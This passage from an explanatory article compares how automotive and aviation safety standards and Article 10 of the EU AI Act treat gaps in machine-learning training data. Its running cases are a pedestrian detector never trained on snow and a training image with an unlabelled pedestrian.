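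All these checks rely on a list of conditions, and the list for the Swedish car may omit snow. ISO 21448 offers some protection because its validation also includes a search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified, for example through long road tests. A road test in January would probably reveal the problem, but if the test takes place in summer, the remaining safeguard is the monitoring that ISO/PAS 8800 expects after the car is on sale.

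### Who has to notice the woman behind the van?

The rules on labels are weaker. The 2019 annex notes that annotation is typically manual, so "there can be a check". It also suggests testing the network on a separately collected and annotated data set. This test could show that the detector overlooks people like her if the second group of annotators labelled such people, but it would not find the missing label itself.

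Under ISO/PAS 8800, a missing label for a person in a training image is a defect in the accuracy or correctness of the data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires applicants to define and verify correct labelling. Neither text is known to require developers to check every image, so whether anyone finds the missing label depends on how the developers choose to check.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how a data requirement can be verified, using an invented requirement for at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. In their test cases, a data set with 11,000 annotated images passes, and one in which only 9,500 of the 11,000 images are annotated fails. This test only counts annotated images, so it would miss an unlabelled pedestrian in an image where three others are labelled. That image would count as annotated, and the data set would pass.

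Her missing label would clearly violate a stricter requirement that every visible pedestrian be labelled, but people would have to search all the images again to verify that the data meet it. If the developers instead require labels for 99% of pedestrians, a data set with a million pedestrians can meet the requirement with 10,000 of them unlabelled, including her. A sample of images can show whether the data meet this limit, but it will probably not include her.

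### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act of 2024 sets legally binding requirements for high-risk AI systems whose models learn from data. Their training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the intended purpose. The European Commission's 2021 draft required data to be free of errors and complete, without the qualifier "to the best extent possible". Rechecks of public street images suggest that hardly any large data set could have met that stricter requirement.

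With the qualifier, a data set containing the unmarked woman can still be lawful, but how hard the developer must have looked for her is less clear. At the pace of the KITTI recheck, searching a million images would take about 130,000 hours. A large carmaker could pay for that, so the search is literally possible. If "possible" includes reasonable cost, a much smaller check would be enough. The article gives no error rate that would settle the question.

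The article sets firmer requirements for missing data. Developers must identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to close them. They must also take account of the system's geographical setting, as far as its intended purpose requires, so a data set without snow would be hard to defend for a system sold in Sweden. Developers also need suitable procedures for labelling, but the article prescribes no method.

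These requirements do not bind the carmaker directly. Article 2 of the Act exempts products covered by the sector laws in Annex I, Section B, from most of its provisions, including Article 10. Those laws include the type-approval rules for vehicles and the rules for railways. The Act instead amends the sector laws so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it adopts technical rules under them. Article 10's requirements can therefore apply to the pedestrian detector only if a vehicle rule adopts them.

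By contrast, the Act as adopted in 2024 lists medical devices in Section A, so Article 10 applies directly if the AI is high-risk. If the training data for the network that detects diabetic eye disease lacks a type of camera, the developer might have to identify that gap.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

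### Properties without pass marks

None of the published texts requires a full definition of a pedestrian, and none sets a minimum share of snow images or a maximum share of missing labels. They differ in what developers have to write down and in how they would treat the two problems:

| Text | What developers specify | Missing snow | Unlabelled woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Requirements for the vehicle, hardware and software | No data rule | No data rule |
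| ISO 21448 | Intended function and validation target | Data must approximate the real world | 2019 forerunner suggests a check |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI and matching data requirements | Data are incomplete | Data are inaccurate |
| UL 4600 | Claims in a safety case | Developer must justify the data | Developer must justify the data |
| EASA guidance | ODD and data quality requirements | Test data do not cover the ODD | Labelling is incorrect |
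| ISO/IEC 5259 | Data quality requirements | Measurable | Measurable |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Assumptions about what the data represent | Developer must identify the gap | Lawful if the developer did what was possible |

Practitioners have criticised the lack of detail. Five of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed said the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. The interviews took place before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, so they are not evidence against it. But Abbaspour and colleagues, who work with that specification, also describe existing standards as high-level and propose measurable requirements to add the missing detail.

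In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO says it considers it impossible to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. The document instead concentrates on how to build a safety argument for each project.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose one car brakes if either its camera or its lidar detects a person, and the lidar misses 1% of people. If the two sensors fail independently, a camera component that also misses 1% leaves 0.01% undetected. A car with only a camera would need a component that misses 0.01% to be equally safe. Any single limit would be too strict for the first car or too lax for the second. (Real sensors rarely fail independently, so the first car's advantage is usually smaller.)

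However, a limit that the developer chooses can be meaningless. Another example data requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues is a test set of at least 2,200 real-world frames. A camera that takes 30 images a second records that many in 73 seconds, so they could all come from one street in one kind of weather.

As a second example, Abbaspour and colleagues require the component that checks the road for the hands-off function to be right at least 99% of the time, to make no more than one error in ten hours, and to calculate its confidence at least five times a second. They present these figures only as a proof of concept. If each calculation counts as one decision, five a second makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours. The 99% requirement alone would permit 1,800 errors in that time instead of one, so an assessor who looked only at that requirement would accept a far worse component.

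They propose correcting such figures by measuring the remaining risk in tests, comparing it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightening the requirements until the system meets the target. ISO 21448 gives several principles for choosing the target, for example that the new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one event per million kilometres takes three million kilometres without an event, and these would have to include driving in Swedish winters.

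Aviation regulators limit the consequences of a gap in other ways. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept machine learning only in items below the two strictest assurance levels, A and B. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees with each applicant on what evidence to provide. An early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who decide whether to follow them. The company had to describe its data, how it had collected them and how the network performed. The FAA then approved a method of compliance for this one function. Such an agreement can fit the product closely, but it takes a regulator's time for every project and gives other developers little guidance.

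A standard could also prescribe the form of the limit and leave its value to the developer. It could require the developer to set a maximum miss rate for each condition in the ODD, derive it from the hazard, and test enough independent cases to support it. The Swedish carmaker has no test images of snow, so it could not support even a lenient limit for snow and would have to record snow images or exclude snow from the ODD. The same rule would not expose the missing label on the woman behind the van, because without a label she is not among the test cases.
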